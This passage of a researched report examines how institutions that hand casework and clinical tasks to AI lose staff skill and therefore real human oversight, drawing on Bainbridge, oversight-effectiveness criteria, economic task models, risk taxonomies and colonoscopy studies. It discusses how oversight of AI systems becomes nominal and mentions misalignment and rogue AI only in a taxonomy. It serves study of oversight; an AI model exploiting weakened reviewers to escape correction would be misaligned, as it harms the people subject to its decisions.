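# Deskilling and the loss of human oversight in institutions that use AI

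## What do deskilling and human oversight mean?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill by a person or an organisation. Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system and has the authority and ability to correct, override or stop it. Deskilling can weaken oversight because institutions that hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) usually keep an employee to check the results, and employees cannot check work they no longer understand.

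In a hypothetical city office, twelve caseworkers decide applications for disability support. Two years ago, each of them read the medical reports, phoned a doctor when two reports disagreed, and wrote a decision with reasons. Now an AI system reads the file and drafts the decision, and the caseworker reads the draft and signs it. Nobody phones doctors any more, and the two caseworkers who joined last year have never written a decision from scratch. When the system misreads a report on a rare disease, no one in the office can say what is odd about the draft. A manager who looked only at headcount and output would see no change, because the office still employs twelve people and closes about 1,000 cases a month.

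The office is invented, but recruiters have described something similar. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) is an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) to evaluate job applicants. It found a slight reluctance among recruiters to take back tasks that used to fill their day. Some, more often the junior ones, feared that they could not do parts of the job themselves. These are recruiters' own accounts of their abilities, which are weaker evidence than a test. Some participants also reported gaining skills, including one who described learning from the spreadsheet formulas that ChatGPT wrote and explained.

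The senior caseworkers' loss of skill is deskilling. The two newcomers never had the skill, so theirs is a case of never-skilling, in which a beginner fails to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which beginners learn it. If one of them thought the misread report was sound and remembered it as the rule, that would be mis-skilling, which is learning something false by accepting AI errors as correct.

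### Two senses of deskilling

Economists and sociologists used "deskilling" earlier in a different sense. In the classic statement, *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Harry Braverman (1974) argued that employers redesign jobs so that workers need less skill. He drew his account of the method from the writings of Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management". Managers first study a trade and collect what its workers know. They then keep that knowledge to themselves, in a planning department, and use it to prescribe each task and the time it may take. Braverman called this division between planning the work and carrying it out the separation of conception from execution.

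The employer gains control and cheaper labour, since a task that takes a week to learn pays less than a craft that takes years. None of this requires machines. Braverman pointed out that assembly-line work is mostly done by hand, with a conveyor to move the parts past the worker. He saw the same change in offices, and in a 1975 talk he described managers moving secretaries into central units that worked like a factory floor.

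Critics objected that Harry Braverman neglected the new skills that workers gain, as John Bellamy Foster records in his introduction to the 1998 edition of *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) adds that Braverman himself thought it too simple to claim that capitalism pushes workers steadily into more menial jobs. He also questioned how official statistics classified skill. In the 1930s, a United States census official put everyone who operated a machine into a "semi-skilled" class, above labourers. By this measure, drivers gained skill when the truck replaced the horse cart, although Braverman saw little reason to think that driving a truck demands more than managing a team of horses. Job titles are also an unreliable measure of skill, so the unchanged titles in the city office don't show whether the skills there have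 changed.

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, deskilling means a change in the person. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines it as the atrophy of a skill the learner once had, through long disuse while AI does the task. Each act of delegation may be reasonable and even efficient, but together they wear the skill away. The paper also calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it discusses, because someone who used to pass an assessment now does worse on it. The decline is visible only where somebody still assesses people without the AI, and nobody does so in the city office.

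Either kind of deskilling can happen without the other. A coppersmith whose employer breaks up his trade still knows how to work copper. A caseworker who has spent two years signing drafts written by software may keep her title, grade and pay but no longer be able to write the decision herself. Taylor's firm kept the knowledge it took from the shop floor, because its planners learned it and recorded it in their files. An office that lets a skill lapse because software does the work may have no employee who still has it.

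From here on, this report uses "deskilling" to mean the loss of a skill that a person or an organisation once had, and calls Braverman's meaning "the older economic sense". We separate the two because current research blurs them. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people's use of AI in three waves, cites Braverman in support of a finding about skills that fade through delegation. Moreover, its figures for complex tasks measure confidence rather than skill, and either can fall without the other. In the last wave, 63.6% of respondents were confident that they could solve complex problems alone, and 59.1% that they could verify the AI's help.

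Redesigning a job can cause the person doing it to lose skills. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a position paper on freelancers, traces how clients stopped ordering translations and began ordering corrections of machine translations, and finds the same shift now in software development. Freelancers build their skills mainly through paid work, so when clients order different work, freelancers lose practice in the old skills. The paper bases this argument on the structure of the market and does not measure anyone's skill.

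### Institutions and what their people know

In this report, an institution is an organisation whose decisions affect other people and which is accountable for them to those people or to the public. Examples include courts, government agencies, hospitals, and private firms with public duties, such as a bank that must screen payments for fraud or a company that runs a power grid.

Much of what such an organisation knows is tacit, meaning that its people use it but nobody has written it down, and some of it nobody could. The caseworkers knew which clinic's reports tend to understate pain and what sort of contradiction deserves a phone call. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained why manuals and courses cannot replace this knowledge. She observed that knowledge of how a complex process behaves develops only through use and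 feedback on whether it worked. People taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will not understand much of it, because they have no framework to fit it into, and they will not remember much either. Files of old decisions are therefore a poor substitute for this knowledge, which an institution keeps only as long as enough of its people keep practising.

### When oversight is real and when it is nominal

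In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) identify four requirements a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system. The overseer must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be able to decide on an action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). For an institution that has to staff and equip a post, it is more practical to ask whether the overseer has authority, information, time and ability. Authority corresponds to causal power and information to epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues say time pressure undermines both. They leave competence out of their definition, but add that an overseer without it is unlikely to be effective, if that is possible at all.

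A caseworker's oversight can fail in different ways, depending on which condition is missing. If she can tick "disagree" but the letter goes out regardless, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. An option that is real but unattractive still counts as authority. If her tick does stop the letter, but the screen shows her only the draft and a score, without the medical reports, she can block decisions but has no grounds for choosing which ones. If she has the reports but only four minutes to read eighty pages, she is back to judging the draft by its tone.

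Management can restore reviewers' time, information or authority with an instruction, but not their skill. A caseworker with full authority, the whole file and enough time will still approve a misread report if she no longer knows what a sound one looks like. Deskilling has then become a loss of oversight. If any of these conditions fails, oversight is only nominal: a person formally approves decisions but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change them.

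Sterz and colleagues stress that effectiveness comes in degrees. Oversight that is effective enough for sorting mail will not be enough for sentencing. Motive also matters. A caseworker may meet all four practical conditions and still approve drafts without proper review because her manager counts closed files, or because she has to write a report for every override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats this partly as a question of job design, on the grounds that people who find an oversight role meaningful and satisfying are more likely to want to do it well.

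Nominal oversight also makes it less clear who is responsible. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an overseer who lacks any one of them is not responsible in that sense, even if their signature is on the letter. People in this position seem to feel this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

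A few measures help distinguish real oversight from nominal oversight. Suppose 50 of the office's 1,000 monthly drafts contain an error, and caseworkers change 40 drafts, only 10 of them faulty. The override rate, the share of all AI outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects, is 4%. The detection rate, the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches, is 10 out of 50, or 20%. A manager who saw only the override rate might conclude that staff intervene regularly, even though they missed 40 faulty drafts and changed 30 correct ones. The detection rate is harder to obtain because someone has to know which drafts were wrong. Testers can estimate it by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and checking whether reviewers catch them.

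Neither rate measures unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task when the AI is unavailable. Much of the dispute is about the gap between a person's performance with the system and without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) judges that people working with AI are often more capable than before, and that people working without it may be less capable than before, but rates the field evidence for the second claim as thin and contested.

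### Bainbridge's argument

The idea that automation can damage the skills people still need to use is more than forty years old. Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She based her argument on engineering experience and other people's studies, not on an experiment of her own.

Bainbridge began with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After watching an automated process for long enough, an experienced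 operator may perform like an inexperienced one. He may then be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy handling.

Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day, but they have had less practice. Their ability to diagnose faults declines along with their manual control, because people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her day were monitored by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

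Monitoring an automated system is hard. Laboratory work on vigilance has shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The harder problem is that the institution asks the operator to judge whether the computer has decided correctly, though it installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can judge at most whether the result looks acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate to begin with, it is unclear on what basis.

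She acknowledged that her argument applies less where alarms go off all day, because operators there get plenty of practice in the ordinary course of work. The danger is greatest where the automation is most successful and people rarely need to step in, and she concluded that institutions may need to spend the most on training in those cases. Operators did not always accept the passive role. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

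Later researchers named related problems, including the out-of-the-loop problem, which is the difficulty of taking over a process that one has been watching but not running. It can affect people whose skills are intact, because they lack a current picture of the situation. The manual operators in Bainbridge's account arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a caseworker shows automation bias if she signs off on a system's recommendation while a report that contradicts it is open on her desk.

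Complacency means checking a system less because it has usually been right, for example by never opening the report. It isn't necessarily laziness. As Sterz and colleagues note, a person who works with a reliable system has good reason to turn to other tasks, and the habit of not checking gets stronger when nothing bad happens for a while.

### What generative AI and agents changed

The machines in Bainbridge's control rooms did calculations and kept physical quantities at values that people had set. Generative AI takes over interpretation. It reads the medical reports, selects the passages that matter and writes out the reasons. AI agents also carry out a series of steps, such as searching records, requesting a missing document and sending the letter, while a person supervises. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post on white-collar work, compares that supervisor to Bainbridge's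 operator.

Some of the change already shows in how people describe their work. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in *Communications of the ACM*, reports on a 2025 survey by Microsoft Research and Hank Lee, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Knowledge workers said generative AI made tasks feel easier, and the researchers found that the workers were leaving the problem-solving to the system and concentrating on gathering and integrating its responses. The recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* delegated to AI parts of evaluating applicants, the core of their profession. The paper describes choosing what to delegate as a skill that heavy use of AI can erode.

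Interpretation is harder to oversee than control. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and suggested that displays show the target value beside the actual one. A drafted decision has no target value, so a reviewer can check it only by reading the file and forming a view. That repeats the work the system has just done, and it takes the same skill that the reviewer has stopped practising. A fluent letter based on a misread report also doesn't look like a failure. Bainbridge also said that an operator who must check a computer's decisions in detail needs it to use methods and work at a speed that the operator can follow. An agent that completes thirty steps before anyone looks does not meet that condition.

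*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers both deskilling and human oversight. Oversight becomes more difficult as systems grow more autonomous, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites a more cautious statement, that using general-purpose AI may alter how people practise and sustain their skills over time. Computer Weekly reports the warning that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory.

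Deskilling depends largely on whether a person still does the task. Augmentation means that AI helps a person do the task, while automation means that AI does it instead. The same software can be used in both ways, even within one office. A caseworker who writes her own decision and then asks the system what she has overlooked keeps practising the judgement that the office will need when the system is wrong. A colleague who signs the system's draft gets practice in reading drafts but not in making decisions.

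## How does this harm differ from unemployment and inequality?

An institution can lose skill and oversight while employment, wages and the distribution of income stay the same. That loss is a separate harm if it leaves anyone worse off even when those three things don't change.

The city office already meets two of the conditions, since all twelve caseworkers keep their jobs and their pay. Each month, 50 of its 1,000 drafts contain an error, and staff catch 10. If the same people would have caught 40 when they still wrote decisions themselves, 30 more wrong decisions now reach applicants.

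Income distribution is harder to hold fixed, because a person who wrongly loses disability support becomes poorer. But suppose that 15 of the 30 errors each month deny support to people who qualify, the other 15 grant the same amount to people who don't, and the two groups are otherwise equally well off. The office spends as much as before, and measures of inequality such as the Gini coefficient don't change, because they depend on how many people have each income, not on who those people are. Fifteen people a month still go without money they are legally entitled to.

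The office also cannot find the 30 errors. If an applicant appeals, the caseworker who reopens the file can judge it no better than she could the first time. If the supplier changes the software and the number of errors doubles, nobody in the office will notice. This inability is a risk that harms applicants only when the software makes errors.

Applicants may still be better off with the software than they were before it. If caseworkers working alone made 100 mistakes a month, applicants gain when only 40 get through. They would gain more if the reviewers could still catch 40 of the 50 mistakes, leaving 10.

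| | Unemployment | Inequality | Deskilling and loss of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | Dismissed workers, people who cannot find a first job, and their households | People whose income or wealth falls behind | People subject to the institution's decisions, and staff who can no longer do the work |
| What is lost | Wages and an occupation | A share of income, and the influence that comes with it | The ability to do the task unaided and to find errors |
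| Which statistic shows it | Unemployment rate, number of people employed | Wage gaps, labour's share of income, Gini coefficient | Detection rate, unaided performance |
| What would repair it | New jobs, retraining, income support | Taxes, transfers, higher wages | Renewed practice and training, and reviewers with time, information and authority |

Income support can replace a dismissed caseworker's salary, though not her occupation. Paying the same sum to the office's remaining staff would not help them recognise when the AI has misread a report. The state could compensate applicants for wrong decisions, but somebody would first have to identify the wrong ones. The office could hire experienced caseworkers from elsewhere, as long as other offices still train them.

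### What economic models measure

Economists often study automation with a task framework developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In this framework, production consists of a range of tasks, each done by either labour or capital, which includes machines and software. Automation lowers labour's share of income by moving tasks from people to capital, while new tasks for people raise it. The net effect depends on whether tasks are automated faster than new ones are created (*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, 2026).

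In the simplest case, every task receives an equal share of spending, and labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. If people do 60 of 100 tasks and machines take over ten of them, labour's share falls from 60% to 50%. If ten new tasks for people then replace ten that machines did, labour's share returns to 60%.

In the city office, software now does the reading and drafting, and the caseworkers have the new task of reviewing drafts. That task counts as labour in the model as long as somebody is paid to do it, whether she catches 40 errors or 10. Her accuracy would affect the model's results only if errors reduced measured output, and an office that counts closed files doesn't measure errors.

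The framework is also a limited guide to unemployment. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the framework is static and that its basic versions assume full employment. In those versions, workers who lose their tasks move smoothly into other work, possibly at lower pay.

In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation's effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. If it removes the difficult parts, less expert workers can enter the occupation, so employment grows and pay falls. Past automation had both effects, according to a summary of the paper from MIT. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks are an example of the first. MIT Sloan reports that their employment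 fell by a third between 1980 and 2018, while their real hourly wages rose by nearly 40%. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) write that when automation removes the difficult parts, pay tends to fall even though the work becomes more productive, because newly qualified workers enter the occupation.

Newer evidence agrees with Autor and Thompson on wages but not on employment. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of scores that rate how much of a job AI could do, describes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. They found that automation predicts stagnant wages and job losses only where it lowers the expertise a job requires, whereas Autor and Thompson found that this kind of automation increases employment. One difference between the studies is that job postings show how many workers employers are seeking, not how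 many people are employed.

In this research, expertise is something a job requires, so a fall in expertise is close to deskilling in the older economic sense. But a worker's own expertise can fall while the expertise the job requires rises. Suppose the city office decides that judging difficult drafts demands more knowledge than the old work did and reclassifies its caseworkers as expert reviewers. Autor and Thompson's model would predict higher pay, and wage data would then suggest that the office's expertise was growing when it was actually declining.

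Some economists do model how skill passes between people. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an expert who automates every task that machines can do hires one novice for each remaining task, so fewer novices work alongside each expert as machines become able to do more. This model comes closer to describing never-skilling than the task framework does. However, it measures the value of skill by the income that skill earns, and an office's ability to catch errors may not earn anyone income.

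### Job losses and inequality without lost oversight

Unemployment can also rise while oversight stays intact. A benefits agency could dismiss 200 data-entry and telephone staff but keep every experienced caseworker, each of whom still decides some cases without the software. Two hundred households would lose income, but the agency would catch as many errors as before. The bookkeepers' history suggests the same, because jobs disappeared while the remaining work became more demanding. However, wages and headcounts do not measure how well the remaining bookkeepers checked the computers.

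Inequality can rise without anyone losing a skill. When automation opens an occupation to less expert workers, its pay can fall behind pay in other occupations. Inequality can also rise when a law firm's lawyers still read every contract themselves and use AI to search for points they missed. If the firm earns more and its owners keep the gain, inequality rises while the lawyers remain as skilled as before.

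An institution can lose a skill even while it is short of workers. US federal agencies still run essential systems written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, too few people have the specialised skills these systems need, which puts the agencies' work at risk and makes modernisation more expensive (cited in Rohde, 2026, *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*). AI did not cause this shortage, and an unemployment rate would not show it.

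### How one harm leads to another

Rohde's main argument links job cuts to lost skill. His paper synthesises other people's research, chiefly on software development, and presents no new data. In his account, AI produces plausible work, and managers mistake it for proof that the organisation no longer needs the human skill behind it. He calls this mistake capability masking. The managers then hire fewer people, run leaner teams and depend more on outside suppliers. Over time the organisation loses knowledge that nobody wrote down and trains fewer beginners, which Rohde calls capability erosion. When many firms do the same, the economy becomes more fragile and power more concentrated.

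The evidence is better for masking than for erosion. Rohde cites a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced open-source developers working on their own large projects were 19% slower with the AI tools of the time, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial shows that people can misjudge what AI contributes to their work. It did not test whether developers lost skill, and Rohde warns against applying the 19% figure to all developers or firms.

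Staff cuts can weaken oversight directly. Rohde argues that when a badly run organisation cuts staff, it has fewer people who can correct the mistakes that AI multiplies. He accepts that AI can help where it supports skilled staff and human review stays in place, but he warns about organisations that use it to justify employing fewer people.

Deskilling can lower pay. A caseworker who can write a sound decision has some leverage, because a replacement needs years to learn the work. If she only approves drafts and can no longer do more, the office can replace her quickly, and she is less able to find a better job elsewhere. Braverman described how employers gain this advantage by redesigning jobs. Employers that use AI may gain it without intending to.

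The supplier of the AI system also gains power. An institution that has built its procedures around one company's software faces high costs if it leaves. Rohde thinks this dependence may go deeper than dependence on a cloud provider, because replacing or retraining a model is often harder than moving software to other servers. Deskilling adds to the problem because an office whose staff can no longer decide cases unaided can't threaten to cancel the contract. It has to accept a higher price or a worse product, and may not be able to tell that the product is worse.

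Lost oversight can take longer to repair than unemployment, even though the two harms have many causal links. The distinction seems most artificial when an office dismisses its experienced reviewers, because one decision eliminates both their jobs and the public's oversight, and quickly reversing it would restore both. If the office waits five years, hiring replacements restores employment immediately, but the new reviewers may need years of cases before they can recognise a misread report.

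Economic statistics might never capture the failures of a disability support office whose caseworkers have lost skill. Applicants have no other office to apply to, and the office pays its caseworkers by grade, not by the number of errors they catch. At a firm whose customers can recognise bad work and go elsewhere, lost skill may eventually show up in wages and profits, so it may not need to be measured separately.

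The critic is partly right, because the test assumed that wrong refusals and wrong grants cancel out, and real errors may not. If software wrongly refuses more people than it wrongly accepts, the loss falls on disabled people, many of whom are poor, so the office's loss of skill increases inequality.

### Where risk taxonomies place deskilling

Lists of AI risks usually separate these harms, but they have no obvious place for an institution that cannot find its own errors. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks from existing lists into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The March 2026 edition covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It puts "loss of human agency and autonomy" under human-computer interaction, and "increased inequality and decline in employment quality" under socioeconomic and environmental harm. Loss of agency appears in 34% of the documents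 and makes up 3% of the risks, while inequality and job quality appear in 44% and make up 4%. These figures measure how often a risk is mentioned, and the repository does not rate how likely or severe each risk is.

Deskilling of individuals fits fairly well under loss of agency, which covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may become "cognitively enfeebled". The city office as a whole fits less well, because part of its problem belongs under overreliance, a separate subdomain about people who trust AI too much. "Governance failure" refers to regulation that fails to keep pace with AI, so it fits the office less well than its name suggests. The categories also overlap. Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to belong to several domains, and their longer description of loss of agency ends with widespread job displacement, which is the subject of the inequality category.

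*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) puts labour markets and inequality under "Economy". It defines "Control" as the risk that AI acts against human interests because of misalignment (goals that conflict with people's), loss of control or rogue AI. That definition does not cover a caseworker who approves an ordinary mistake by an AI system because she can't recognise it, although she too has lost control of the outcome.

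Financial news shows a similar gap. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used a statistical model to find recurring topics in 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025, and matched those topics to the repository's domains. Shen found enough matching coverage to build a daily news measure for socioeconomic and environmental harm, but not for human-computer interaction, the domain that includes overreliance and loss of agency. Individual articles may still have discussed these problems, because the method finds only recurring topics.

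Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI developers and technical researchers have neglected deskilling and addiction to AI. They searched for keywords in the technical documents of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and in the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety. Only 10 dealt with cognitive and mental health. Two were about addiction, and the search found none about deskilling. The developers' documents also contained little about these subjects compared with hate speech or cyberattacks.

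Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, but acknowledge that these rest heavily on their own perception. Companies prioritise risks that the law already covers and problems that could put users off. Researchers can recognise a toxic sentence in a single output, but they can see a skill fading only over many conversations, and quick results are easier to publish. Chalkidis and Søgaard also think that academic research has come to follow the industry's agenda.

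Their count is too narrow to show that researchers neglect the problem in general. A search of titles and abstracts can miss papers that study the problem under another name, such as automation bias. Much of the research on deskilling appears outside AI conferences, in medicine and human factors, and *Brainrot* itself draws on a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Chalkidis and Søgaard write about individuals who rely on AI assistants and leave socioeconomic risks aside, so they do not consider whether an institution can still find its own errors.

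## Do professionals get worse at their work after using AI?

The evidence is thin, and the two most direct studies, both of doctors, reached different results. Experienced doctors in Poland found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after their clinics had introduced it. In Norway, doctors who had used a similar tool and then stopped performed about as well as before. Trials with programmers and online volunteers also found worse results after AI help, but they mostly show people failing to learn or making less effort, rather than losing skills they already had.

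### Why unaided work can get worse

Suppose the software in the city office fails for a day and a caseworker has to decide an application herself. She may do it badly because she has not written a decision for two years and has forgotten how. Losing a skill through disuse, as Bainbridge described in plant operators, is deskilling in the strict sense.

She may also do it badly because the law changed last year. She has seen the new rule in hundreds of finished drafts, but the software applied it each time, so she never learned to apply it herself. In that case, she has failed to gain a new skill, though her old ones may be as good as ever.

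Or she may still be able to decide the case as well as before, but not try as hard. Once she is used to getting an answer in ten seconds, she may find it tedious to spend an hour reading the medical reports, and skim them instead. She might start making the effort again as soon as her manager mentions that the case is going to court.

Professionals who do worse work after using AI may have forgotten a skill or may be making less effort. The applicant gets a bad decision either way, but the cause matters to the office because a forgotten skill may take months of practice to rebuild, while people who are making less effort may only need a reason to try. Most studies don't show which has happened, because they measure how well people perform without AI, and a doctor who has forgotten what a growth looks like gets the same score as one who isn't looking hard.

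### Doctors who worked with AI and without it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected polyps on the screen while the doctor looks. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

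Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 for a separate trial. They used it on some days and not others, so the same doctors continued to do colonoscopies both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the centres' records to compare unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. The study excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the tool's arrival, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

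Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (22.4%). The drop is six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for differences between the patients, such as age and sex, and found an odds ratio of 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. This means that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31%.

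Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy.

The detection rate was 25.3% with the AI on, higher than the 22.4% the doctors managed without it in the same months but lower than the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that randomised trials used to promote these tools exaggerate what the AI adds if the doctors in them alternate between AI and unaided work and using the AI makes their unaided work worse.

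The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Their procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustment missed. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but this cannot be checked because the records did not include how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

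Budzyń and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high rate to fall back on its own. The largest drop, of 12.1 points, came at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. However, the later group included more men and more sedated patients, and both differences would normally raise the rate.

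If the AI did cause the drop, lower effort seems a more likely reason than forgetting. Three months is a short time to lose a skill after 27 years, and these doctors still did almost half of their procedures unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, was surprised by the result and put it down partly to overreliance. The paper cites two earlier experiments in support. In one, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI, and in the other, doctors reading mammograms (breast X-rays) detected significantly less when they expected AI support.

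### What happened after the AI was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which the researchers planned the comparison in advance. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival groups. The trial followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Together they did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Six counted as experienced because they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

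The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. After they lost access to it, neither group performed significantly differently from how it had at the start, so the trial found no lasting loss or gain in skill. Some doctors' rates rose and others fell, with three in each group ending lower than they began.

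The trial found no significant change among the experienced doctors, but this does not rule out a decline. The odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would correspond to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, a drop of about five percentage points, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The estimate accounts for which doctor did each procedure but not for differences between patients.

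Everyone went through the phases in the same order, and people change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. The inexperienced doctors' first and last phases were 17 months apart on average. Doctors in training usually improve over that much time, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about them.

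The two studies also counted different things. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size. The Norwegian trial counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which doctors sized by eye against an instrument, whether or not a laboratory had found them to be adenomas. Pedersen and colleagues call this their most important limitation. A doctor who began to overlook 3-millimetre adenomas would score worse in the Polish study but might not in the Norwegian one. The Polish doctors' detection of advanced adenomas did not change, which fits the explanation that they mainly missed small ones.

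Pedersen and colleagues favor an explanation based on timing. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. The decline may therefore disappear once the AI is gone. If so, it looks more like lower effort than lost skill. But the Norwegian doctors aimed to do at least 100 unaided colonoscopies in the last phase, which also gave them a lot of practice. If a doctor started that phase badly and recovered, the poor start would barely affect the average. In any case, an institution that uses AI every day is closer to the Polish situation, because its staff never get a long stretch without the tool.

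A larger Japanese study, covering 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, is more reassuring about unaided work (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving in the procedures they did without AI, and the others showed no significant change. The study did not assign patients at random, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for reasons other than AI.

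*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that when doctors worked without AI, they found more large adenomas and their detection rate for invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors by directing them to trivial growths. Such distraction could impair a doctor's work with the AI even if the doctor's own skill were intact.

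Sánchez (2026) reviews AI in clinical reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The review rests mainly on nine studies, including a colonoscopy study of skill retention but not the Norwegian trial. Sánchez also reports strong results for doctors using AI. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. The trial did not test whether using AI changed how well the radiologists read mammograms without it.

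### Learning something new with AI

Professionals have to keep learning new skills, and AI can interfere with that even when it doesn't weaken the skills they already have. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this on 52 software developers, more than half of whom had at least seven years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

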